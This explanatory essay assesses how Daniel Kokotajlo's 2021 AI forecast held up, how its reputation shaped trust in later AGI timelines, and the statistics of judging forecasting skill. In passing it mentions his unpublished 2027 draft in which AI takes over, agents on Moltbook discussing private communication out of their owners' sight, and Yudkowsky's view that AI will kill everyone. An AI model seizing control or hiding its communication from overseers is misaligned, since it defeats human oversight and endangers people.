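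In 2021 Kokotajlo imagined an AI assistant that could compare prices and buy a USB stick, and he predicted that the first really useful assistants would arrive in 2026. Events mostly support these predictions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, consumer agents struggled to get widespread use in 2025, but coding agents took off. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year. Early in 2026 an open-source assistant called OpenClaw attracted a lot of attention. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* describes it managing calendars and finances, making purchases and doing research on the web.

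Kokotajlo gave himself slightly too much credit in the interview. He said he had predicted good agents for 2025, with their own computers and the ability to browse the web. *What 2026 looks like* doesn't predict useful assistants until 2026, and its section on 2025 is mostly about the game Diplomacy and doesn't mention browsing. This shows how a forecaster can remember a loosely worded forecast as more accurate than it was.

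Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build agents. He expected them to combine the game-playing systems of the 2010s with language models and train the result on games. Instead, they built training exercises out of mathematics, programming and web research. He predicted that an AI would play Diplomacy well in 2025, but one called Cicero did so in 2022. It matched human players only when they didn't know it was an AI, and it led to nothing like the general assistants he had described.

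Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side. Most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process an enormous number of images to play them, and few customers would pay for that. Games were still hard for general-purpose models in 2026. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, taking about 112,000 steps.

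Programming hardly appears in the 2021 story, apart from an imagined assistant that builds a professor's website. This is a serious omission if the story is used as evidence about AGI, because Kokotajlo's later forecasts depend heavily on AI speeding up AI research by writing software.

He also underestimated the models of 2025, writing that they "aren't smart enough to generate any particularly helpful new ideas". The Center for AI Safety reported that in the first weeks of 2026 the researcher Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to disprove a decades-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems proved much harder results later that year. Spicer had already found the predictions up to 2024 too cautious about what models could do. But in December 2022, Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the models available by then to be somewhat better than they were.

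### Propaganda and separate internets

Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. He expected campaigns to train models on how people's opinions shifted after they read something, and then to use those models to choose what people saw. He thought this would make politics so dysfunctional by 2026 that people would call it a miracle that the United States was not in a civil war. He told Collier that he had basically gotten this prediction wrong.

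He was less sure why. He had usually said that governments, parties and companies were slower to use the technology for bad purposes than he had feared, but he had begun to doubt that explanation. Collier suggested that models are hard to slant. She said even Chinese models give much the same answers on many controversial questions, because developers train them on similar texts. Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would use a slant too slight to notice. He thought it possible that the effect was as big as he had predicted and that nobody had realised.

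This defence fails because, although a hidden influence might escape notice, Kokotajlo also predicted changes that everyone would see, such as an internet divided into political territories. In his story, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" version of the internet with its own email, social network and payment system. In 2021 a reader objected that such a split would take longer than a few years, and Kokotajlo conceded that a complete right-wing internet by 2024 was probably too bold.

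Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter and Donald Trump founded Truth Social. When Spicer's grading came out in 2025, Kokotajlo joked that things were perhaps basically on track, then pointed out that Twitter still had plenty of left-wing users. By 2026 he cited those users as his reason for calling the prediction a failure. Collier pointed out that AI was supposed to cause the split in Kokotajlo's story, and Kokotajlo conceded that AI had not been needed to create the new networks.

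### Chips and the physical world

Kokotajlo thought the chip shortage would start to ease in 2024 because the industry would have built "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Spicer found that seven had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. According to Collier, the shortage got worse, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo's prediction of a "new chip shortage" in 2026 was therefore half right, since there was a shortage but the old one had never ended.

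His timing was also off on export controls. He described a chip battle between the United States and China in his section on 2024, but Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the United States had already restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. A generous grader could still mark the prediction correct, because he wrote only that the battle was under way in 2024, which was true.

Collier raised the common view that people who expect AGI soon underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He said that factories were one case among many, that he had also predicted no self-driving cars, and that he had slightly underestimated how fast people would take up AI. He is right about adoption, since he predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and more than a billion people now use AI. Collier answered that adoption differs from physical construction,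 which also seems right. The self-driving prediction was too pessimistic, given Waymo's driverless rides, so Kokotajlo erred in both directions about the physical world. The error about factories matters more for AGI, because developers need chips to train and run their models.

He also judged that he had slightly underestimated AI's effect on economic growth. He had written that AI products would not yet have accelerated world growth in 2026. Neither he nor Collier gave a figure, and AI could add to output without accelerating world growth.

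Spicer's impression, from skimming his own list, was that the technical predictions did better than the social ones. This is only roughly true of the later years. The economic prediction about revenue was one of the best, and the technical prediction that games would lead to agents failed. It is more accurate to say that Kokotajlo was good at predicting what AI developers would do and sell, and worse at predicting outcomes that depended on people outside the AI industry, such as chip manufacturers and political campaigns.

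### Chatbots on their own feelings

Kokotajlo also predicted that users would constantly ask chatbots about their feelings and would find flat denials boring. Chatbots would therefore learn to talk about what they found painful and to complain that "the system is rigged".

In October 2023 he reversed this prediction, arguing that a handful of large companies controlled the best models and could train them to avoid the subject without losing many customers. When he spoke to Collier in 2026, he treated the original prediction as partly right. Companies had begun with flat denials, as he had predicted, and some had since moved away from them. Anthropic had written a constitution meant to shape the character of its model Claude, and did not want to make Claude deny having feelings in case the denial was false. Collier thought Anthropic had done this out of conviction, with little pressure from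 the market, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably given market forces too much weight.

Moltbook, a social network launched early in 2026 on which AI agents post and humans may only watch, is at most indirect evidence for Kokotajlo's prediction, which was about what popular chatbots would tell ordinary users. Agents there discussed consciousness and complained about their owners' dull instructions, but not all of the widely shared posts were genuine. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had traced two of the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that didn't exist.

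### The unpublished year

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached a catastrophe, a utopia or something equally final. In December 2022 he explained that he had stopped because AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and he had found this difficult to write. He wanted the takeover on record because he thought many readers who expected AGI to take 20 years or more had found the published part plausible without noticing where it was heading.

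Kokotajlo said that the same underlying trends had produced both the published years and the draft. If so, the story's accuracy up to 2026 is some evidence for what he expected next. But AI agents developed differently from how he described, which weakens the case for trusting the next step in his reasoning. He could reply that they still arrived roughly when he predicted, so the trend can't have depended much on the details. This reply is less convincing because he attributed getting the exact years right partly to luck.

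## How did credit for early forecasts pass on to AGI timelines?

Kokotajlo was already influencing other people's AGI timelines before most of his 2021 story could be checked. The evidence is a survey from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any user of the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, two websites with a lot of discussion of AI risk, could rank the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) reported the 91 participants' answers in *Deference on AI timelines*.

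Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and was best known for Bioanchors, a long report that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below this group.

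Neither group included Gwern, who had written the best-known essay on scaling, or Amodei, whom Yudkowsky had publicly credited with predicting GPT-3. So a reputation for being right about scaling did not automatically make someone an authority on AGI timelines. Cotra's reputation rested on a published model whose assumptions anyone could inspect, rather than on a correct prediction.

But that may not be why people chose her. The survey collected only names, so we can't tell whether respondents trusted Kokotajlo for his 2021 story, for his arguments, or because they knew him. At the time of the survey, the story had been public for 14 months and only its predictions for 2022 had come due, so respondents can't have chosen him because of the events of 2023 to 2026 that later made the story famous.

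### How far the survey can be trusted

The respondents chose to take part, and Clarke and McCaffary doubted that they were representative even of the two forums. They also noted that it is unclear how much checking turns a borrowed view into one's own. One respondent later wondered whether they had claimed an independent view when they had confusion, strong intuitions and beliefs picked up from the people around them. That respondent thought their timeline was strongly influenced by Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years, though they would have given both less weight if they had come across them fresh. Another reader suggested that the survey might really have measured whom people claim to defer to.

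For both reasons, the survey probably understates deference. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular people on the list were deferring to the more popular ones. He concluded that someone who talked to many people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than he had expected.

Clarke and McCaffary tried grouping people whose views rested on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bioanchors report in one group, Yudkowsky and his institute MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a third by himself. Even this grouping probably overstates how independent Kokotajlo was. He told Collier that when he wrote the 2021 story he had been looking at Cotra's work on how fast developers were scaling up their models, and that his "trillions of parameters" came from extending those trends. Someone who moved towards Cotra's view in 2022 and later towards Kokotajlo's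 was therefore partly responding to the same work twice.

### The 2021 story as a credential

By 2025 people were openly citing the story as a reason to listen to Kokotajlo about AGI. Scott Alexander began his introduction to *AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten with it. After praising the story's accuracy, he wrote that he wasn't the only one who had noticed, because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later. The hiring is weak evidence of this, because ChatGPT didn't exist a year after the story, so OpenAI can't have been responding to most of the accuracy Alexander described. It may have been impressed by Kokotajlo's reasoning, but Alexander didn't say how he knew OpenAI's reasons.

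On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the 2021 story with predicting chain of thought, models that run longer before answering, sweeping controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs, though they acknowledge that it also got many things wrong. In their description of the team, they write that Kokotajlo's predictions "held up well" and link to Jonny Spicer's grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had commented on the first version of the grading, so it was not fully independent of the people who later cited it.

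Accounts for wider audiences tended to leave out the errors. A 2025 video by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same list of successes as the *AI 2027* website, described Kokotajlo as known for being "very early and very right", and mentioned no failures. Kevin Roose was more careful in his New York Times column, which also ran as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote that a number of the 2021 predictions had proved prescient, and that this had convinced Kokotajlo that such forecasting was valuable and that he was good at it. If so, the record increased Kokotajlo's own confidence as well as his readers'.

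The team had other credentials besides the story. Lifland was first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and Alexander counted another member's early investment in Anthropic as a practical form of successful forecasting. A leaderboard ranks people on many questions with clear answers, but few of those questions resemble AGI. The investment is a very different kind of evidence, since an investor can make a large profit on a bet they thought would probably fail.

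### Did the credential change anyone's mind?

People clearly cited the 2021 story, but it is much harder to show that it moved their timelines. The 80,000 Hours video claims that "the world sat up and listened" when Kokotajlo wrote his next forecast, which implies that his record was the reason. About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that US Vice President Vance was among its readers. But *AI 2027* might have found a large audience without the earlier success, because it was a dramatic story that a popular blogger had helped to write, and it was published when the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting AGI within five years.

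In his column, Roose cited Kokotajlo's record as a reason to take him seriously, though he still disagreed with him. Roose already thought that powerful AI was coming soon, but he doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he was wary of forecasts in which progress meets no major bottlenecks. He also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said Kokotajlo's forecast did not seem grounded in scientific evidence.

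A few people described how the record of early forecasts affected their own beliefs. Collier told Kokotajlo that some of the later events in *AI 2027* struck her as implausible, but that she then looked back at the 2021 story, saw how much of it had come true and felt worse. She described herself as a "sensible moderate" by instinct, but she agreed with a recent online argument that the bullish futurists had a better record on AI than the moderates. She had therefore extended the credit from one forecaster to everyone who shared his general outlook, including people who had never made a specific prediction. She did not say whether, or how far, her own timeline had moved.

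The clearest case of deference comes from a 2025 argument about the mathematical model behind the *AI 2027* timelines. A commenter complained that its authors had tuned the details to fit their intuitions, and that this was a different kind of evidence from extending a well-supported trend. But the commenter had never relied much on the model, and had updated only on the fact that "these authors have these intuitions". The commenter gave that fact more than trivial weight because the authors were smart and had a good record of predicting AI, so showing that the model was wrong would barely have changed the commenter's timeline. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the model to his beliefs, though he probably had to some extent, and that the modelling was a significant reason Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028.

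How much credit readers give also depends on what they knew at the time. Another commenter was amazed by the 2021 story but found *AI 2027* rather ordinary, and wondered if this was because they had barely known how deep learning worked in 2021. Many of the story's current admirers became interested in AI after ChatGPT, so they can't easily judge how surprising its predictions would have seemed in 2021.

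In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander again cited Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy", this time to introduce a policy proposal. He also credited *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026. But he stressed that the new plan was a wish list, not a prediction. Someone can be very good at forecasting what AI companies will build without having special insight into what governments should agree to.

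Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, raises a similar concern. She argues that forecasters earned their reputations when the important questions were mostly technical, and that they may not deserve the same trust on politics, the economy and culture, which will increasingly determine what happens with AI. This affects AGI timelines too, because governments could slow development, a possibility that the AI Futures Project's forecasts now leave out. A reader who wants to know when AGI will arrive therefore has to add a guess about politics, and the 2021 story is weak evidence of skill at that. Nardo also writes of what "our track record" shows, although her main examples are the two scenarios that Kokotajlo led, which suggests how a whole community can come to take credit for one member's forecasts.

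### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Anyone who defers to forecasters because of their past successes should also count their failures against them. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) applied this reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The dispute was about the size of the risk rather than when AGI would arrive, but the same reasoning applies to timelines. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, but argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had spent a lot of time on the subject.

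Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had imagined a few programmers in a basement finding some deep insights and writing an AI that needed little computing power and could rewrite itself. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, which have since turned out to be central, although he also praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

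Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes. Such a selection is a reasonable way to correct a flattering picture, but readers can't judge the whole record from it. Kokotajlo's case has a similar selection problem, but in his favor, since his 2021 story already had a good reputation when Spicer graded it.

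Some readers objected to judging Yudkowsky by what he wrote at 20. One compared it to digging up a high-school essay, and noted that he had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Another answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from your record. Both have a point, since a forecaster who learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but still made it. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology prediction was unusually relevant because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's current one about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he organised his working life around that belief.

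Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. On this view, we should use people like Yudkowsky to decide which ideas to take seriously, and worry less about their exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve extra weight. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

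Ngo then argued with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, about how much the exact probabilities matter in practice. Ngo imagined a project that is worth funding only if Yudkowsky is right about a few claims, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90 per cent likely and everyone else thinks are 10 per cent likely. If a funder halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence and gives the result 30 per cent of the weight, the funder's probability is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.2, compared with 0.1 if the funder ignores Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two was too small to change many decisions, given how uncertain everything else was.

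Shah answered that the differences could be far larger. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, then preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, pandemic prevention keeps more than half its value. Even at 95 per cent, another participant's guess at Yudkowsky's real view, it would lose 95 per cent of its value.

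Ngo's advice works for some uses of AGI timelines and not others. The early forecasters' records are a good reason to take seriously the idea that AGI could arrive within a decade, which was the main thing most people needed to hear in 2021. But a student deciding whether to start a six-year degree would have to plan very differently for a median of 2029 than for one of 2040, so she needs to know whether the forecaster is usually overconfident or tends to expect things too early.

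### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it properly. He had given evidence of overconfidence without weighing it against Yudkowsky's greater experience. He would also have added caveats to one of the more technical examples or left it out, and explained how he found his examples. He had read a lot of old material a few years earlier, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and written the post after Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" alarmed people. A commenter pointed out that the two clearest errors came from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they couldn't support a claim about every stage of it.

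He stood by the view that people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers. He also kept his argument that being the first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the most reliable judge of it, because one way to be early is to be too confident. This applies to the early language-model forecasters. In 2020, someone who expected every trend in AI to continue would have been right about scaling without weighing the evidence especially well. The same habit could now give them an AGI date that is much too early.

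Garfinkel's evidence that people were deferring to Yudkowsky was suggestive but not conclusive. He said that "Death with Dignity" had caused a big reaction but contained no substantial new arguments, so people must have been responding to Yudkowsky's belief itself. One reply pointed out that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the months before. Another suggested that people may read the arguments on both sides and then defer to Yudkowsky about how to weigh them. That seems plausible, and people easily mistake that kind of deference for persuasion.

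### Forecasters who defer to one another

The same discussion included an example of double counting. A commenter thought people should give more weight to the fact that Nate Soares, the director of MIRI, was also very capable and had reached much the same conclusions as Yudkowsky. Someone replied that a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky would be unlikely to become director of MIRI, which Yudkowsky helped found. If an organisation chooses people partly for their views, their agreement is weak evidence that those views are correct.

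Forecasters can also borrow from one another directly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecast of the Automated Coder, its milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The simplest version of the method starts with coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift at the milestone at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

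Kokotajlo estimated that the doubling time was five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted for an unusually strong recent model, suggested about three and a half. He chose a longer figure because he partly deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both sensed that the doubling was slower. The milestone is about 21 months away if the doubling time is five months, and about 15 if it is three and a half. He didn't say what figure he would have chosen alone, but if it was close to the surveys' figure, deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt moved this version of his forecast about six months later.

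Deferring like this is sensible, and it may well have made his forecast better. But it can mislead readers who then combine the forecasts. Suppose Dora's own view is that AGI will arrive in 2029 and Emil's is 2035. Emil respects Dora, so he gives her view the same weight as his own and publishes 2032. A reader who averages the two published dates gets the middle of 2030, whereas averaging their own views would give 2032. She has unknowingly given Dora's view three times as much weight as Emil's. She could avoid this if forecasters published their views from both before and after hearing from each other.

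Something similar can happen inside one person's forecast. Kokotajlo estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using coding uplift, company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. He was struck that the answers nearly matched, and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen uncertain inputs for all three himself. The team said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but might still have steered unconsciously towards what they already believed. The agreement is some evidence for the forecast, but weaker than if three people who had never spoken had each used one method.

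Kokotajlo and Lifland have not simply copied each other. A reader of the August update noticed that their medians for AGI had not drawn closer together, even though the forecast dates were getting near, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred forecasting groups to keep varied views without pressure to conform. The second reader has the better argument, at least when neither forecaster has new evidence. If Lifland and Kokotajlo split the difference, the public would see two respected forecasters agreeing on a date and would probably trust it more, even though each had only deferred to the other.

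## How much skill does a correct bold forecast show?

A forecast is bold if most informed people thought it unlikely when its author made it. If it comes true, the author may have understood something that others missed, or may have been lucky. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the answer depends on. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of skill after the hit = odds of skill before the hit × (chance of the hit if skilled ÷ chance of the hit if unskilled)

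The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 5 per cent of forecasters are skilled, and a skilled forecaster would make a particular bold, correct call 30 per cent of the time, while an unskilled one would make it 2 per cent of the time. Before the call, the odds that a given forecaster is skilled are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 15, so the odds afterwards are 15 to 19, or a probability of about 44 per cent. The call makes skill almost nine times as likely, but the forecaster is still more likely to be unskilled and lucky, because unskilled forecasters outnumber skilled ones 19 to 1.

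These figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the idea was already circulating and an unskilled forecaster had a 15 per cent chance of making the same call, the hit raises the probability of skill only from 5 to about 10 per cent. If only 1 forecaster in 100 is skilled and the other original figures are unchanged, the hit raises the probability to 13 per cent. A second, independent hit of the same kind would raise the original 44 per cent to 92 per cent.

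### Somebody nearly always calls it

If 200 forecasters with no skill each have a 2 per cent chance of making the call, on average four of them will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 98 per cent. Joe Keohane argued in a Boston Globe article, quoted in *Inside the Paradox of Predictions* (2011), that however strange an event is, somebody will have predicted it, and that person may well have a terrible record. So the mere fact that a few people foresaw the rise of language models is hardly any evidence that forecasting it took skill.

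Selection of this kind doesn't change the 44 per cent. A crowd of 200 that includes ten skilled forecasters should produce three skilled hits and about four lucky ones, which is the same proportion. Selection is a problem when one forecaster makes many bold calls and we hear only about those that worked. The economist Steven Levitt told the Freakonomics podcast that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two. Levitt pointed out that people who make a wild prediction that comes true have every reason to remind us of it, while nobody gains much by listing their failures.

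An unskilled forecaster who makes 20 bold forecasts, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right, has a 33 per cent chance of getting at least one right, while a skilled forecaster is almost certain to. If we hear only that someone got one right, and don't know about the other 19, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 3 and the probability of skill is only 14 per cent.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is fairly good evidence of skill. He put his predictions in one public document, so the failures are as easy to find as the successes, and Spicer graded both. Few people in 2021 were writing dated, year-by-year accounts of AI's future. If a dozen unskilled forecasters had each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeded would have been only about 21 per cent. But anyone else who wrote such an account and got it wrong has had no reason to mention it since, so nobody knows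 how many there were.

### When a hit is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study business decisions, went further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), arguing that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence that someone is a poor forecaster.

Their formal model starts from the fact that extreme outcomes are rare. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who consider all the available information seldom predict such outcomes. People who rely on gut instinct or overreact to a single clue predict them more often, so they correctly predict more of the ones that happen.

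Suppose inflation jumps in 20 of 1,000 quarters. A warning sign appears before 16 of the jumps and before 98 of the 980 ordinary quarters, so when it appears, the chance of a jump is 16 in 114, or 14 per cent. A careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no will therefore always say no. An excitable forecaster who says yes whenever the sign appears catches 16 of the 20 jumps but is wrong in 102 quarters. The careful forecaster catches none of the jumps but is wrong in only 20 quarters.

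Anyone in this example who correctly predicts a jump must be the excitable one. A second correct prediction wouldn't be evidence of skill, because he makes both for the same bad reason. That is why Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, can say that even two bold successes are more likely to be a fluke, although two independent hits in the first example made skill 92 per cent likely. The results differ because the first example assumed that skilled people make more of the correct bold calls, while Denrell thinks that unskilled people do.

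The result depends on the sign being weak evidence. If the sign appeared in only five ordinary quarters, a jump would follow it 76 per cent of the time, and the careful forecaster would predict jumps too. So a correct extreme forecast counts against its author when the evidence at the time was too weak to justify it, because people with good judgment would not have made it.

### The Wall Street Journal forecasts

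Denrell and Fang tested the idea on economists. Every six months the Wall Street Journal asked about 50 of them to forecast figures such as interest rates and inflation, and Fang told Freakonomics that she had checked seven surveys in a row. Economists who stayed close to the conventional view were the most accurate overall. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others.

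Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast was the closest in the last survey. Sohn was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two surveys he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In two laboratory experiments, people whose wild predictions had come true were on average the worst predictors. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell found that the people who made such predictions were those who tolerated risk and didn't mind disagreeing with others.

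A reviewer on the markets website Daily Speculations was unimpressed by the study. The economists' forecasts covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average forecast. The correlation between forecasters' success at predicting these outcomes and their average error was 0.53. The reviewer argued that this result was inevitable, because people whose forecasts are often far from the average will have large errors the rest of the time.

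This is a fair explanation of the result, but Denrell and Fang give the same one themselves, so it doesn't refute them. The 20 per cent threshold seems a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the study to AI. If the average forecast for inflation is 2 per cent, then 2.5 per cent counts as extreme. A correlation of 0.53 also accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so an economist could easily have predicted some unusual outcomes correctly and also forecast the rest well.

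Later evidence from Germany supports part of the finding. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* (Deaves, Lei and Schröder, 2019) studied a panel of stock market forecasters and found that the weak ones tended to give extreme forecasts, with ranges that were too narrow. But it also found that dropping forecasters with poor recent records made the survey somewhat more accurate. So past accuracy gives some indication of future accuracy, even in a market, when the record covers ordinary forecasts as well as dramatic ones.

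### Do the early forecasters fit this pattern?

The economists who strayed from the consensus were less accurate because the consensus was good. The consensus on AI was poor. Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated recent progress, and in a period like that a forecaster can beat the consensus on ordinary questions simply by expecting more. Denrell and Fang's data therefore don't show that the early forecasters were bad at their job. But after a run of high outcomes, it is easy to mistake a forecaster's high expectations for knowledge.

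Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a larger random part. A "perfect" forecaster knew the first part exactly. An "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5 to the forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5 per cent of outcomes |
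|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error over all the outcomes was about four times as large, but anyone who looked only at the highest outcomes would have preferred him. Checking how all of a person's forecasts turned out, instead of starting from the outcomes, avoids this mistake. Spicer did this with the 2021 story, so his grading is much better evidence of skill than a list of surprising developments that Kokotajlo had mentioned in advance.

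AI progress since 2020 may have been unusually fast, like the highest 5 per cent of outcomes. If so, every forecast from that period was tested in conditions that favour people who always expect a lot. One way to check for this is to look at the errors. A forecaster with a constant upward bias should err mostly by predicting too much, and should rarely be right about what will fail to happen.

Kokotajlo passes this test reasonably well. He overestimated political upheaval but underestimated self-driving cars and the models of 2025. He also correctly predicted that the early apps mostly wouldn't work and that really useful assistants wouldn't arrive before 2026. phylliidadev, who in 2020 expected AGI within one to three years, looks much more like the extremist. Both correctly believed that language models would keep improving, and a reader who knew only that they were early believers in scaling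 would have trusted them equally.

It also matters whether well-informed people at the time thought the evidence was strong enough. Kokotajlo recalled in 2025 that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the story seemed about right. If so, he resembles Nate Silver, a different example of Denrell's. Silver had just called all 50 states correctly in a US presidential election when an interviewer asked Denrell whether Silver was another lucky contrarian. Denrell answered that Silver hadn't gone against the crowd in any bold way, but had said what many others were saying, more precisely, and seemed a good predictor.

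This means Kokotajlo did not make a reckless bet that happened to succeed. It also means the story was less bold than it looks now, so it is weaker evidence that he has a talent those other people lack.

### Claims that stand or fall together

The 35 claims that Spicer graded don't rule out luck as well as 35 independent predictions would. Kokotajlo wrote his predictions for each year on the assumption that the earlier years had gone as he described, and many of the predictions have a common cause. Once chatbots became popular, hype, revenue, investment and many half-working apps were all likely to follow. The failed predictions were also related. Those about automated propaganda, dysfunctional politics and an internet split into territories all came largely from one belief, that AI would quickly become very good at changing people's minds.

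Statisticians have a simple correction for this. If every pair of claims has the same correlation r, the average score of n claims is only as informative as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 35 claims and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 34 × 0.3, or 11.2, so the effective number of claims is about three. Even 1,000 claims at that correlation would count as only slightly more than three, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

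Dependence between claims can greatly weaken the evidence for skill. Excluding the nine claims that were ambiguous or partly correct leaves 19 right and 7 wrong. If a skilled forecaster gets 60 per cent of such claims right and an ordinary one gets 40 per cent, each correct claim multiplies the odds of skill by 1.5 and each wrong one divides them by 1.5. If the claims were independent, the surplus of 12 correct claims would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130, and raise the probability of skill from 5 to 87 per cent. If the 26 claims are worth only three independent ones, the surplus shrinks to about 1.4, the multiplier falls to about 1.8, and the probability of skill ends up below 9 per cent.

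Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.3 is a guess. If it were 0.1, the 35 claims would count as about eight independent ones. Some of the claims also had little to do with each other, which a single average doesn't show. For example, the size of 2024's largest training run didn't depend on whether politicians used chatbots.

Counting ideas instead of claims leads to a similar conclusion, though. The story rests on perhaps five ideas: developers would keep scaling at about the same rate, they would turn text predictors into chatbots and then agents, people would pay for the results, AI would transform persuasion, and the chip industry would catch up. The first three were right, although agents came about differently from how he described. The fourth was wrong, and the fifth was mostly wrong. This is a good record, but on only about five questions, far fewer than 35.

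### Skill or attention?

Thane Ruthenis (2025), who was trying to decide how seriously to take *AI 2027*, asked Kokotajlo whether his success came from making unusually good predictions or from paying attention to the right things when nobody else did and then extending the trends in a fairly basic way. Ruthenis reasoned that if Kokotajlo's advantage was attention, it should shrink now that other people are watching the same things.

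Kokotajlo answered that the two were the same. In his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions is to look at the right things while others ignore them and then make fairly basic extrapolations.

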